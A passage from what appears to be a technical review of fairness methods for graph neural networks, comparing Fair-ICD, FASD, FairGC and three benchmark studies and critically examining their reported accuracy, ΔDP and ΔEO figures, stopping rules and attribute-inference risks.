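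Wo and colleagues' method, Fair-ICD, changes each person's neighbours. It keeps links between groups. For a link within a group, it looks for someone in the other group whose features closely match the neighbour's and redirects the link to that person. On Pokec-n, the average user still has 16.5 neighbours, but the number from the other region rises from 0.7 to 8.1. The number of users with no neighbour from the other region falls from 46,134 to 8,183. A small network then learns to predict the average features of these new neighbourhoods, much as in FairSIN, and an adversary removes further traces of S.

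Redirecting links preserves the features a person receives from neighbours, but may not preserve the information those neighbours provide about the label. For example, person 1 is friends with person 2, who earns 30 and lives outside district B. Fair-ICD would replace this link with one to person 6 in group 1, who has the same income and also lives outside district B, even though person 2 repaid and person 6 defaulted. On Pokec-n, about 45% of the links in the new graph do not represent real friendships.

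With a GCN on Pokec-n, Fair-ICD lowered ΔDP from 3.8 to 0.7 points and raised accuracy from 68.6% to 69.1%. Wo and colleagues contrast this with "edge-dropping" and "feature-masking", which both lowered accuracy, but their scores are identical to those of NIFTY and FairVGNN, which differ from Fair-ICD in many other ways. Fair-ICD's score also reflects its adversary, which is meant to discard information about S. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of replacing neighbours, and Pokec-n is the only graph they tested.

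### Cleaning pieces of the graph by diffusion

Alchihabi and Guo's method, FASD, generates new versions of small pieces of the graph instead of editing selected links. It adapts diffusion models, which learn to generate data by adding random noise to real examples and training a network to estimate and remove that noise.

FASD first samples many small subgraphs and trains a GNN to predict S from them. It then adds random noise to each subgraph's features and links, and a deliberate change that makes S easier to predict. Two more networks learn to estimate the combined disturbance, one for features and one for links. To clean the data, FASD applies these networks to the original subgraphs, as if the bias already in them were a disturbance to remove. It then deletes weak links and trains an ordinary GNN on the cleaned subgraphs. The final prediction for a person is the average over all the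 subgraphs that contain them.

The cleaning needs S but no task labels. Useful information survives mainly because FASD starts from real subgraphs, instead of pure noise like other diffusion models, and stops after a few steps. Alchihabi and Guo found that two to five steps worked best. One step left much of the bias, and more than five reduced both accuracy and fairness. Their only measure of what survived was the final model's accuracy.

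The table compares FASD with Graphair's published scores and with the same GNN trained on the uncleaned subgraphs. Cells show accuracy, ΔDP and ΔEO.

| Graph | Graphair | Uncleaned subgraphs | FASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 69.4 / 2.6 / 4.6 | 67.5 / 3.3 / 4.8 | 69.2 / 0.9 / 4.5 |
| Pokec-z | 68.2 / 2.1 / 2.8 | 67.7 / 3.9 / 4.7 | 66.2 / 2.3 / 2.0 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4 / 2.0 / 1.6 | 65.0 / 2.7 / 2.8 | 66.3 / 0.8 / 0.9 |

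Cleaning narrowed both gaps on all three graphs. It raised accuracy by more than a point on NBA and Pokec-n but lowered it by 1.6 points on Pokec-z. FASD was one to two points less accurate than Graphair on the Pokec graphs, and its ΔDP was clearly smaller on Pokec-n but not on Pokec-z. When Alchihabi and Guo used only random noise, without the deliberate change, ΔDP on Pokec-z was 4.8 points, so ordinary diffusion alone didn't remove the bias.

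Other diffusion methods generate whole new graphs. *FAROS* (Badaoui, Kharouiche and colleagues, 2025) switches the sensitive attribute of some nodes partway through generation. It sets how many nodes to switch, and when, so that links become independent of S while the relation between nodes and their links stays close to the original. It uses that relation as a proxy for accuracy, so it protects the graph's general structure rather than the information about a particular label.

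### FairGC and condensed graphs

Graph condensation replaces a large graph with a much smaller artificial one, so that training takes less time and memory. Models trained on condensed graphs tend to be more biased than models trained on the full data, according to *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (2025), partly because the artificial nodes often have no recorded group. *Graph Condensation* (2024) describes two early remedies. FGD estimates the missing groups and penalises differences between them, and GCARe trains against an adversary.

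FairGC, by Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), builds a condensed graph of artificial nodes, each with a label and a group. For Pokec-n it creates about 3,300 nodes, 5% of the original number, with the same shares of positive labels and of each group as the training data. It then protects the task's information directly by adjusting the nodes' features so that a small network can predict the labels from them. Finally, it links nodes with similar features. None of the published equations for building the condensed graph uses the original links.

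Gao and colleagues say that FairGC matches the joint distribution of labels and groups, but their equations match the share of each label and the share of each group separately. That leaves the base-rate gap undetermined. Suppose there are six artificial loan applicants, with three people in each group and four who repay, as in the original. The base-rate gap is zero if two people in each group repay, but 67 points if three in group 0 and one in group 1 do.

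On Pokec-n with region as the sensitive attribute, FairGC had an accuracy of 70.5% and a ΔDP of 0.6 points, compared with 69.3% and 3.8 for GCond, a standard condensation method. On AMiner-L, a large network of co-authors, FairGC had an accuracy of 90.8% and a ΔDP of 1.1, compared with 89.3% and 8.1 for GCond. The result on Credit is less informative because FairGC's accuracy of 77.9% was about what a lender would get by assuming that nobody defaults, and GCond's ΔDP was already only 0.6 points. Gao and colleagues don't report models trained on the full graphs, so we don't know how much condensation itself worsens the results.

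It is also unclear how much of FairGC's fairness comes from the condensed graph. FairGC includes its own model, which combines each node's features with a summary of the graph's overall structure and trains at first on softened labels. With this model and an ordinary condensed graph, ΔDP on Pokec-n already fell to 0.7 points. The scores for FairGC without this model are almost identical to GCond's, so they don't show how an ordinary GNN would perform on FairGC's graph. Someone who received only the graph couldn't count on getting the published fairness gaps.

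### A graph edited for one task

Using one task's labels to choose the edits makes the edited graph less reusable for other tasks. Suppose a second company wants to predict which of the six loan applicants have high incomes, from the network alone. In the original graph, two of the seven links (1–3 and 4–6) join people with similar incomes, so label homophily for income is 29%. The ideal edit for repayment deletes both of these links, and all three remaining links join a high earner to a low earner. Label homophily therefore rises to 67% for repayment but falls to zero for income.

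The data owner could publish a separate graph for each task, but anyone who obtained several could combine them. Applying the same rule to income prediction would keep links 1–3, 3–4 and 4–6. Together, the income and repayment graphs would contain five of the seven original links.

### Labels that record past discrimination

Every method that protects label information assumes that the labels are worth protecting. Dai and Wang warn that historical data may contain patterns of past discrimination. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that even a system that reflects the world accurately can harm a group that has suffered such discrimination.

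Suppose person 5 repaid but the records wrongly list a default. The link between person 5 and person 4, who also repaid, would then appear to join different labels within a group, so HSCCAF's rule would delete it. The rule would keep the link between person 5 and person 6, who did default. If a lender then approved persons 1, 2 and 4, its decisions would match the records in all six cases. The recorded ΔEO would be zero because person 5 would no longer count as someone who repaid, but the true ΔEO would be 50 percentage points. ΔDP, which doesn't use labels, would still be 33 percentage points.

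Biased labels also violate the assumptions behind CAF's theory. Guo and colleagues assume that the label depends only on content and is independent of S across the population. If past lenders favoured group 0, the recorded label depends on S. The content half then can't both predict the label fully and be free of S, which is the conflict behind Zhao and Gordon's minimum for the error rates. In the worst case, where everyone in group 0 has a positive label and everyone in group 1 a negative one, CAF can't find any match with the same label in the other group.

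Editing without labels doesn't solve this, since the final classifier still trains on the same records. The problem is especially serious for Bail, where papers describe the label as a court's bail decision and the sensitive attribute is race. *Networked Inequality* (2023) refuses to use that dataset because it enables what the paper calls carceral technology. It adds that making a model fairer shouldn't distract from whether anyone should use it at all in some settings.

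## Three benchmark studies of fair graph learning

Most of the results so far come from the people who proposed the methods and also chose the graphs, settings and competing methods. A benchmark study runs several methods under the same conditions. Qian and colleagues and Dong and colleagues each published one for fair graph learning in 2024, and *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) added networks of up to 1.1 million people. The studies aren't fully independent of the methods. Yushun Dong led the work on both EDITS and one of the 2024 benchmarks, and Suhang Wang helped design FairGNN and co-wrote Qian's benchmark.

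| Study | Fairness methods | Graphs | Runs per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | FairGNN, NIFTY | the six usual graphs and seven new ones | 5 |
| Dong and colleagues | FairWalk, CrossWalk, FairGNN, NIFTY, EDITS, FairEdit, FairVGNN, InFoRM, REDRESS, GUIDE | seven | 3 |
| Sasaki | FairGNN, NIFTY, FairSIN, FairGB, FairDrop, BIND, undersampling | nine | 5 |

FairGNN and NIFTY are the only methods tested in all three benchmarks. None of the three tested Graphair or FairAug, so the benchmarks provide no direct evidence about either. Sasaki also left out EDITS, on the grounds that FairSIN outperforms it.

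### A network that ignores the links

Qian and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on the features alone and compared it with a GCN, FairGNN and NIFTY. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent, then ΔDP and ΔEO in points.

| Graph | Features only | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4 / 7.3 / 3.3 | 71.5 / 36.7 / 28.8 | 69.8 / 1.8 / 2.0 | 70.4 / 4.8 / 3.4 |
| Bail | 88.13 / 0.76 / 4.4 | 84.49 / 7.43 / 4.3 | 84.5 / 7.3 / 4.3 | 77.7 / 5.0 / 4.5 |
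| Credit | 76.9 / 2.3 / 1.8 | 73.6 / 11.5 / 9.6 | 73.4 / 4.4 / 3.0 | 73.5 / 8.6 / 6.4 |

The features-only network matched the GCN's accuracy on German and beat it on Bail and Credit, with a much smaller ΔDP on all three. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the links, which mostly repeat information in the features.

We can check this using their counts of each kind of link. The table compares the share of links that join people with the same label, or people in the same sensitive group, with the share expected from random linking.

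| Graph | Same label | Expected by chance | Same group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 59% | 58% | 80% | 57% |
| Credit | 74% | 66% | 96% | 84% |
| Bail | 78% | 53% | 52% | 50% |

In the German dataset, neighbours in the graph are usually of the same gender, but their credit ratings are no more alike than those of strangers. Averaging over neighbours therefore strengthens the gender signal without adding information about credit risk. The GCN's accuracy did not change, but ΔDP rose from 7 to 37 points.

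In Bail, by contrast, the links carry information about the label, but a person's own features already predict it 88% of the time. Neighbours have similar features, so they tend to mislead a model about the same people whose own features mislead it. Averaging over about 33 neighbours also blurs the details of the person's own record.

Links in Bail are hardly segregated by race, so segregation can't explain the GCN's larger ΔDP. The labels may explain it, since 41.4% of one racial group and 33.9% of the other have a positive label, and this 7.5-point gap is close to the GCN's ΔDP of 7.4. The features-only network had almost no ΔDP, but its ΔEO was no smaller than the GCN's, so whether it was fairer depends on the measure used.

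The Credit result seems to be an artefact of four runs in which the features-only network gave everyone the same label, making both gaps zero. Over five runs, its ΔDP averaged 2.26 points with a standard deviation of 4.51, and its ΔEO averaged 1.78 with a standard deviation of 3.56. Gaps can't be negative, and five such numbers have a standard deviation of twice their mean only if four of them are zero (using the formula that divides by five). The accuracies fit the same pattern. Giving everyone the more common label is right 77.9% of the time on Credit, and four runs at 77.9% and one at 73.0% produce the published average of 76.91% and standard deviation of 1.94, to within rounding.

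On Credit, the network that ignored the links apparently made the same prediction for everyone in four of its five runs. In the fifth, its accuracy was about 73.0% and its ΔDP was 11.3 points, almost identical to the GCN's 73.6% and 11.5. These results give no evidence that ignoring the links made predictions fairer when they differed between people.

On the networks that record actual relationships, the links improved accuracy. The GCN beat the features-only network by 4.2 points on Pokec-z, 2.7 on Pokec-n and 4.7 on NBA. But the fairness methods often lost this gain. On Pokec-z, FairGNN did about as well as the features-only network, with an accuracy of 66.0% against 65.2% and a ΔDP of 2.4 against 2.8. FairGNN clearly beat the features-only network only on NBA.

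*DHG-Bench* (2025) found partly similar results for hypergraphs, in which one link can join more than two nodes. The features-only network ranked best on both fairness measures but worst on accuracy. Ignoring links therefore often makes predictions more equal, but improves accuracy only where the links are poor.

### When to stop training

A model passes through hundreds of stages during training, and researchers have to choose one to test. Qian and colleagues found three rules in use. FairGNN's code discards stages below a preset accuracy and AUC, then takes the fairest of the rest. NIFTY's code takes the stage with the lowest validation loss. When NIFTY's designers ran FairGNN for comparison, they took the stage with the highest validation AUC, so the comparison used a different rule for each method.

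Qian and colleagues applied all three rules to NIFTY on the German graph. They also published a second set of results for the same method and graph in their appendix.

| Rule | Accuracy | ΔDP | Accuracy, appendix | ΔDP, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest stage above a threshold | 69.2 | 2.58 | 70.0 | 1.67 |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.2 | 8.16 | 71.2 | 1.09 |
| Highest validation AUC | 61.6 | 5.55 | 65.6 | 6.86 |

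In the main test, changing the rule moved ΔDP from 2.58 to 8.16 points with no change in accuracy, a bigger difference than many papers report between rival methods. But the lowest-loss rule gave the largest gap in the main test and the smallest in the appendix, so part of the effect is probably noise. Every accuracy is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests a test set of 250 people. If a model approves nine in ten of them, chance alone shifts ΔDP by about four points.

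The highest-AUC rule reduces accuracy more consistently. Compared with the lowest-loss rule, it lowered NIFTY's accuracy in both tests on the German dataset. It also lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 70.3% on Bail and from 74.2% to 60.4% on Credit. At a given stage of training, a model can rank people well and still put the cut-off between approval and refusal in a bad place. NIFTY's designers had applied the highest-AUC rule to a rival method.

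Qian and colleagues propose one rule for everyone. It keeps the stages whose accuracy, AUC and F1 are all within 5 to 10% of the best value reached, then picks the one with the smallest sum of ΔDP and ΔEO. (As printed, the procedure tries each threshold from 95% down to 90% without stopping, so the loosest one always decides.)

This is a clear improvement on mixing rules, but on imbalanced data it can still select a model that gives everyone the same label. On Credit, giving everyone the more common label yields an accuracy of 77.9% and an F1 of 87.6, about as high as any method reaches. The AUC can also be respectable, because the model's scores may still rank people correctly even if they all fall on one side of the cut-off. A stage like this passes all three tests, and because both its gaps are zero, it beats every stage at which the model predicts both labels. This is probably why the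 features-only network gave everyone the same label in four runs out of five.

### Seven new graphs

Since the old graphs were poor tests, Qian and colleagues built new ones in which links should both help prediction and add bias. Syn-1 and Syn-2 are artificial networks of 5,000 people. New German, New Bail and New Credit are the old graphs with some links added or removed. Sport and Occupation come from Twitter. Sport links 3,508 basketball and baseball players who follow one another, with race as the sensitive attribute and the player's sport as the label. Occupation links 6,951 users in psychology or computer science, with gender as the sensitive attribute and the field as the label.

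The table shows accuracy and ΔDP. The base-rate gap in the second column follows from the published group counts.

| Graph | Base-rate gap | Features only | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 0.7 | 78.8 / 1.8 | 87.0 / 11.0 | 85.1 / 1.8 | 80.2 / 15.8 |
| Syn-2 | 11.7 | 71.0 / 10.5 | 79.0 / 22.0 | 74.7 / 1.2 | 73.1 / 31.9 |
| New German | 7.5 | 71.4 / 7.3 | 82.1 / 24.5 | 77.5 / 18.9 | 74.4 / 4.3 |
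| New Bail | 7.5 | 88.1 / 0.8 | 92.2 / 10.0 | 91.6 / 9.3 | 80.5 / 5.4 |
| New Credit | 5.6 | 76.9 / 2.3 | 82.6 / 16.9 | 79.0 / 6.8 | 75.7 / 6.9 |
| Sport | 85.5 | 66.9 / 30.4 | 95.2 / 81.1 | 94.5 / 78.5 | 89.0 / 70.2 |
| Occupation | 33.5 | 78.6 / 21.4 | 81.7 / 25.2 | 80.9 / 22.8 | 78.1 / 20.9 |

The GCN now has higher accuracy than the features-only network on all seven graphs, but also a larger ΔDP. Neither fairness method does well on all seven. FairGNN almost eliminated the gap on both artificial networks but hardly reduced it on New Bail. NIFTY widened the gap on both artificial networks.

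Syn-1 is the most informative of the seven. Both groups have nearly the same share of positive labels, so the GCN's 11-point gap comes from the links rather than from a difference in outcomes. FairGNN removed most of the gap, lost only two points of accuracy and stayed six points ahead of the features-only network. Fair graph learning is meant to achieve this result, though Syn-1's conditions were designed to make it possible.

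The three revised graphs are weaker evidence because Qian and colleagues used people's true labels, apparently including those in the test set, to choose which links to add or delete. On New German, they deleted 4,000 links between men with different credit ratings and added 2,500 between people of the same gender with the same rating. A GCN can then infer a test person's label partly from links that the researchers added or kept because of that label. Researchers can use these graphs to compare methods, but not to measure how much real links would help.

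Sport has a different problem, which is that 92% of the white players play baseball, compared with 7% of the black players. A model that predicted every player's sport correctly would have a ΔDP of 85.5 points, so the GCN's 81.1 mostly reflects this real difference, and its ΔEO is only 3.5. A low ΔDP on Sport is a sign of a bad predictor. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, a model with a ΔDP of zero would have error rates that add up to at least 85.5 points across the two groups, which limits its accuracy to under 58%.

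### Ten methods on seven graphs

Dong and colleagues tested more methods, ten in all. Seven are designed for group fairness, which ΔDP and ΔEO measure as equality between groups. The other three, InFoRM, REDRESS and GUIDE, are designed for individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly. The seven graphs are the full Pokec-z and Pokec-n, German, Credit, Bail, and two new co-author networks, AMiner-S and AMiner-L. In the AMiner graphs, the sensitive attribute is the researcher's continent and the label is their research field. For every method, Dong and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest validation loss.

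EDITS ran out of memory on both Pokec graphs and both AMiner graphs. The accuracy, AUC, ΔDP and ΔEO results for the other three graphs are below.

| Graph | Always predicting the common label | Plain GCN | EDITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 70.0 | 66.9 / 67.4 / 32.4 / 23.4 | 62.3 / 60.0 / 0.2 / 2.2 |
| Credit | 77.9 | 76.4 / 62.6 / 20.6 / 19.2 | 71.0 / 61.1 / 10.7 / 7.7 |
| Bail | 62.4 | 86.7 / 84.6 / 8.5 / 6.9 | 91.0 / 92.3 / 7.4 / 4.6 |

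EDITS did best on Bail, where it had higher accuracy and smaller gaps than the plain GCN. On Credit it halved ΔDP but lost five points of accuracy. On German it nearly removed the gap, but it was less accurate than simply approving every applicant. The plain GCN also fell below that baseline on German, as did every method for group fairness except FairVGNN, which reached 70.1% accuracy.

The figure of 0.2 on German should be treated with caution, because the published value is 0.18 with a standard deviation of 1.78. Three gaps that average 0.18 must all lie between 0 and 0.54, so their standard deviation can't be that large. Perhaps Dong and colleagues averaged signed differences, so that a gap in favour of men in one run could cancel a gap in favour of women in another. Or the standard deviation may belong to some other quantity. The standard deviations are also impossibly large for the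 smallest gaps of FairWalk and CrossWalk, the methods Dong and colleagues recommend to users who care most about group fairness. FairWalk's ΔDP on Pokec-n, for example, is 0.29 with a standard deviation of 2.12.

Some of those small gaps come with very weak predictions. CrossWalk, which steers random walks across the boundary between groups, had a ΔDP of 0.35 on German, but its AUC was 51.4, barely better than ranking customers at random. On Pokec-z, FairWalk had an AUC of 64.9, slightly above the plain GCN's 64.2, so weak prediction doesn't explain its smaller gap there.

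Improving individual fairness can worsen group fairness. Each of the three methods for individual fairness did best on the measure it was designed to improve, but on the German dataset all three had a higher ΔDP than a plain GCN, between 34.2 and 42.3 points compared with 33.0. If men in the data resemble other men more than they resemble women, treating similar people alike can widen the gap between predictions for men and women.

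### Why EDITS could run on Pokec before

The original EDITS tests included both Pokec graphs, but the later benchmark lists EDITS as running out of memory on them. Both reports can be right, because the original tests used small versions of the graphs, from which Dong and colleagues had removed every user with incomplete information, while the benchmark used the full versions.

The full Pokec-z has about nine times as many people as the filtered one, so it has 78 times as many pairs for EDITS to adjust. One copy of the matrix grows from 0.2 gigabytes to 18, and training has to hold several copies at once. The benchmark's other failures fit this explanation. Credit, which worked, needs 3.6 gigabytes per copy, and AMiner-S, which failed, needs 6.2.

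The filtered users aren't a random sample either. By Sasaki's counts, half of the filtered Pokec-z users have a positive label, compared with 29% of the labelled users in the full graph. People who complete their profiles may well differ from those who don't, so the original results don't show how EDITS would perform on the whole network if there were enough memory to run it.

FairEdit, which also changes links, failed on the same four graphs as EDITS, while FairVGNN failed on both AMiner graphs and FairGNN failed on AMiner-L. Dong and colleagues recommend EDITS, among others, for a good balance between accuracy and group fairness, but their rankings exclude graphs on which a method ran out of memory. EDITS is therefore ranked only on German, Credit and Bail, the three graphs whose links Qian and colleagues consider uninformative, and the benchmark has no result for it on a network of real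 relationships.

### People in knowledge graphs

Sasaki extracted new networks from YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, three large public databases of facts. The nodes are people and the links are relationships such as parent and child or siblings. The label is occupation. In YAGO and DBpedia it separates politics, government, education and academia from arts and entertainment, and the sensitive attribute is whether the person comes from a Western country. In Wikidata it separates politicians from everyone else, and the sensitive attribute is gender. Many people lack one of these values; of the 152,035 people in DBpedia, only 3,257 have both.

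Sasaki added Credit, Bail and both versions of each Pokec graph to these. Seven fairness methods and a plain model, each run on four backbones with three stopping rules, give 96 combinations per graph.

The F1 and AUC rows in the published tables appear to be swapped. Predicting "politician" for everyone in Wikidata gives an F1 of 80.1, and the plain GCN has 80.07 in the row labelled AUC. On Credit, a constant prediction gives an F1 of 87.6, and the same row has 87.50. The homophily columns for Pokec also look reversed. They list about 95% for the label and 46 to 59% for the sensitive attribute, which is region, but Dai and Wang's link counts show that 95% of links are within a region.

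Datasets with the same name again differ between studies. Once double counting and people's links to themselves are removed, Sasaki's Credit graph has about 137,000 links, a tenth of the number in Qian and colleagues' version. On the full Pokec graphs, Sasaki's plain GCN had an accuracy of 89 to 90%, compared with 66 to 70% in the other two benchmarks, a difference too large for tuning to explain easily. These figures can be compared within Sasaki's study but not across studies.

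The next table shows a GCN's accuracy and ΔDP, and the stage with the highest accuracy. The base-rate gaps and the shares of the more common label follow from Sasaki's group counts. Undersampling normally means leaving some people from over-represented groups out of training.

| Graph | Base-rate gap | Common label | Plain | Undersampling | FairDrop | FairSIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 5.6 | 77.9 | 78.2 / 3.8 | 78.1 / 2.2 | 78.0 / 1.4 | 78.6 / 4.9 |
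| Bail | 7.5 | 62.4 | 91.3 / 8.3 | 85.2 / 9.9 | 90.4 / 7.6 | 91.2 / 9.4 |
| Pokec-n, filtered | 3.3 | 55.5 | 66.5 / 7.9 | 66.6 / 3.7 | 63.9 / 7.8 | 67.1 / 8.0 |
| Pokec-z, filtered | 3.2 | 50.3 | 68.6 / 7.1 | 65.0 / 1.8 | 68.8 / 10.6 | 68.9 / 6.5 |
| Pokec-n, full | 1.5 | 71.6 | 89.1 / 2.6 | 87.9 / 2.8 | 85.2 / 1.6 | 87.7 / 3.1 |
| Pokec-z, full | 6.6 | 70.8 | 90.1 / 6.3 | 88.0 / 4.4 | 89.1 / 9.8 | 89.5 / 6.2 |
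| YAGO | 2.1 | 51.9 | 69.9 / 24.4 | 69.5 / 23.6 | 61.6 / 12.5 | 71.1 / 22.1 |
| DBpedia | 12.5 | 61.1 | 54.9 / 10.0 | 56.7 / 11.9 | 56.0 / 7.1 | 60.0 / 18.0 |
| Wikidata | 55.7 | 66.8 | 67.1 / 2.0 | 72.2 / 19.5 | 66.7 / 2.0 | 73.0 / 21.1 |

Sasaki concludes that pre-processing often improves fairness and that in-processing tends to improve accuracy. The ΔDP results are roughly consistent with this. FairDrop had a smaller ΔDP than the plain model on six of the nine graphs, and undersampling did on five. Among the methods that work during training, FairGNN had a smaller ΔDP on five graphs, FairSIN on three and NIFTY on one. BIND, which removes the people who contribute most to bias, increased ΔDP on both graphs where it finished. FairSIN did much worse here than in its designers' own tests, where it nearly eliminated the gap on Pokec-n.

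### Small gaps from models that predict nothing

Several results look different when compared with the "common label" column. On Wikidata, the plain GCN's accuracy (67.1%) and F1 are about what always predicting the same label would give, so its ΔDP of 2.0 shows very little about fairness. The same is true of FairDrop and of FairGNN, which has the smallest ΔDP on that graph (0.22) and an accuracy of 66.5%. Only FairSIN and undersampling learned much about who is a politician, and their gaps are around 20 points.

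On DBpedia, no method in Sasaki's study reached 61.1%, the score for giving everyone the most common label, so the ranking of methods there has little practical value. Credit is nearly as uninformative, because every method scored within a point of what always predicting the most common label would score. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) has a similar problem on Credit. All seven fairness methods it tested were between 69 and 75% accurate, and only the plain GCN, at 78.1%, did as well as always predicting the most common label.

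With FairDrop, ΔDP on YAGO falls from 24.40 to 12.53 points and accuracy falls from 69.85% to 61.61%, but the spread between runs suggests that this is not a simple trade of accuracy for fairness. Sasaki reports variances rather than standard deviations. FairDrop's variances correspond to standard deviations of 10.5 points for ΔDP and 7.9 for accuracy, compared with about one point each for the plain model.

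These figures could be explained by two of the five runs giving everyone the same label, with an accuracy of 52% and no gap, while the other three had an accuracy of 68% and a ΔDP of 21. The averages would then match the published ones, and the variances would match almost exactly, including the one for ΔEO. If that is what happened, most of the apparent gain came from the two failed runs, and FairDrop's working models lost about two points of accuracy while reducing ΔDP by only three or four points.

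By the same reasoning, undersampling on the filtered Pokec-z seems to have done better than its average. The variance in F1 is consistent with one run at zero and four near 65. Without the failed run, accuracy was about 68.4%, close to the plain model's 68.6%, and ΔDP was about 2.2 points instead of 7.1. On the filtered Pokec-n, undersampling halved ΔDP with no loss of accuracy and no sign of a failed run. These are probably the study's strongest pre-processing results, even though undersampling is one of the simplest methods.

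FairDrop instead raised ΔDP on the filtered Pokec-z, from 7.11 to 10.58 points. This goes against its purpose, because it removes links within regions, which make up 96% of the network's links. Sasaki tried values of δ from 0.1 to 0.4. Even at the highest, which would delete 87% of the links, about 72% of the remaining links would be within a region. With another backbone and stopping rule, FairDrop's ΔDP was 4.9, slightly below the plain model's 5.2. On the full Pokec-z, however, FairDrop increased ΔDP under both set-ups.

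### How much the stopping rule decides

Sasaki used Shapley values to calculate how much of the variation in each result comes from the fairness method, the backbone and the stopping rule. Shapley values credit each factor with its average contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The shares for the stopping rule were as follows.

| Kind of graph | Accuracy | ΔDP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
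| Credit and Bail | 2% | 38% | 49% |
| Pokec | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| Knowledge graphs | 44% | 47% | 50% |

On knowledge graphs, the stopping rule affected ΔDP about as much as the fairness method did. The fairness method accounted for 49% and the backbone for 4%. Researchers who choose a favourable stopping rule for their own method can therefore produce a difference as large as the one they attribute to the method.

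The plain model on YAGO shows how large this effect is. With a GCN and the most accurate stage, it had a ΔDP of 24.4 points and an accuracy of 69.9%. Sasaki also tried H2GCN, an architecture for networks in which linked people often differ, with a mixed rule that rewards accuracy and F1 and penalises both gaps. This lowered the plain model's ΔDP to 7.3 points and its accuracy to 58.9%. ΔDP fell further than it did with FairDrop, even though no fairness method was used.

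A score that combines accuracy and fairness can still rank a constant prediction above a trained model. Sasaki's mixed rule adds accuracy and F1, then subtracts half the sum of the fairness gaps. On Wikidata, a constant prediction that labels everyone a politician scores 0.668 + 0.801, or 1.47. FairSIN, the most accurate method with a GCN, scores 1.38 on its test figures, so it would rank below the constant prediction. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) measures the straight-line distance from perfect accuracy and zero ΔDP. For Qian and colleagues' results on Credit, this distance is 0.29 for the GCN, 0.27 for FairGNN and 0.22 for the constant prediction, which again ranks best.

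Before comparing gaps, researchers could exclude any run that doesn't beat both the constant prediction and the features-only network. This minimum requirement would help more than a better formula. Another useful check is to list false positive rates beside accuracy and the two gaps, as Ye and colleagues do.

### Which trade-offs the labels force

Sasaki reports that accuracy and unfairness rise together on knowledge graphs. Across the combinations, the correlation between accuracy and ΔDP was 0.88 on YAGO, 0.84 on DBpedia and 0.67 on Wikidata, compared with 0.11 on Bail and −0.33 on the full Pokec-n. But a correlation like this can arise simply because some models fail and have low accuracy and no ΔDP, while working models have higher accuracy and some ΔDP.

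The base-rate gap helps to distinguish trade-offs that no method can avoid from those that a better method might. On Wikidata, 77% of the men and 21% of the women are politicians, so a perfect predictor would have a ΔDP of 55.7 points. A model that is right about 90% of each group must have a ΔDP of at least 35.7 points. No method can therefore achieve both parity and high accuracy for each group on this dataset.

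Overall accuracy would hardly reveal the errors that come with a ΔDP of zero, because women make up only 18% of the labelled people in Wikidata. A model could call 77% of each group politicians, classify every man correctly and reach an overall accuracy of about 90% with a ΔDP of zero, yet be wrong about 56% of the women. ΔEO is the more sensible target for this graph because the actual share of politicians differs between men and women.

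On YAGO the base-rate gap is only 2.1 points, while the plain GCN's ΔDP is 24.4, so a perfect predictor would remove nearly all of the model's gap. YAGO still has the strongest correlation of the nine graphs, and the cause must lie in the features and links or in how the models use them. An imperfect model may need information tied to nationality to predict occupation at all, in which case reducing the gap would lower accuracy until better data became available. None of the methods avoided this tradeoff.

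The filtered Pokec graphs are the most encouraging case. Their base-rate gaps are just over 3 points and the plain GCN's ΔDP is 7 to 8, so more than half of the ΔDP is in excess of the base-rate gap. Undersampling removed roughly that excess without reducing accuracy.

### Methods that run on a million people

Some methods are impractical on large graphs. BIND finished within 24 hours only on the two filtered Pokec samples. FairGB, which rebalances the training data, ran out of memory on the full Pokec graphs and all three knowledge graphs. NIFTY ran on Wikidata with a GCN but not with H2GCN. FairDrop, undersampling, FairGNN and FairSIN all ran on Wikidata's graph of 1.1 million people using a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. For the same graph, one copy of EDITS's matrix would take up 4.9 terabytes.

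Researchers have been slow to adopt the newer graphs. In July 2026, the only real-world graphs Zhu and colleagues tested on were still Bail, Credit and the two Pokec samples. They also used three artificial networks.

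## Attribute inference after cleaning, and data where the attribute is missing

The benchmark studies measured whether predictions treat two groups equally. An organisation that publishes a cleaned graph may also want to stop readers from working out each person's group. Papers often merge these two aims, but hiding S is more demanding. If a graph hides S completely, ΔDP must be zero, by the limit based on the best attacker's accuracy. But predictions can be equal across groups while the graph still reveals each person's group.

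### Equal decisions from a graph that reveals the groups

At its strongest setting, FairDrop left only one link among the six loan applicants, between persons 3 and 4, and the lender's ΔDP fell to zero. But anyone who knows how FairDrop works can tell that two people who are still linked belong to different groups. If person 4's group is public, they can infer person 3's.

The same would happen in a large graph such as Pokec-z, where this setting keeps only the links between regions. An attacker who learns one user's region could work out the region of everyone connected to that user, directly or through others, because every link leads to the other region. A sensitive homophily of zero therefore reveals as much as a homophily of 100%. Hiding S requires a share of within-group links close to what random linking would produce.

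Task labels can also reveal S, and cleaning the features and links doesn't prevent this. In Qian and colleagues' Sport network, predicting a player's race from the sport alone gives a balanced accuracy of about 93%.

### Distance covariance

*MAPPING*, by Ying Song and Balaji Palanisamy, pursues both aims. It cleans features and links before training, and Song and Palanisamy then attacked the cleaned graph to see what it still revealed. They measure the dependence between the data and the sensitive attribute S with distance covariance, which can handle all the features at once.

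The calculation starts with the distance between every two people, once in their features (a_kl for persons k and l) and once in S (b_kl, which is 0 within a group and 1 between groups). Each distance is then centred by subtracting the averages of its row and column and adding the overall average. With A_kl and B_kl for the centred distances and n for the number of people,

V² = (1/n²) · Σ A_kl · B_kl.

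Over a whole population, V² is zero only if the features and S are independent. In a sample, it is usually slightly above zero by chance, even when they are independent.

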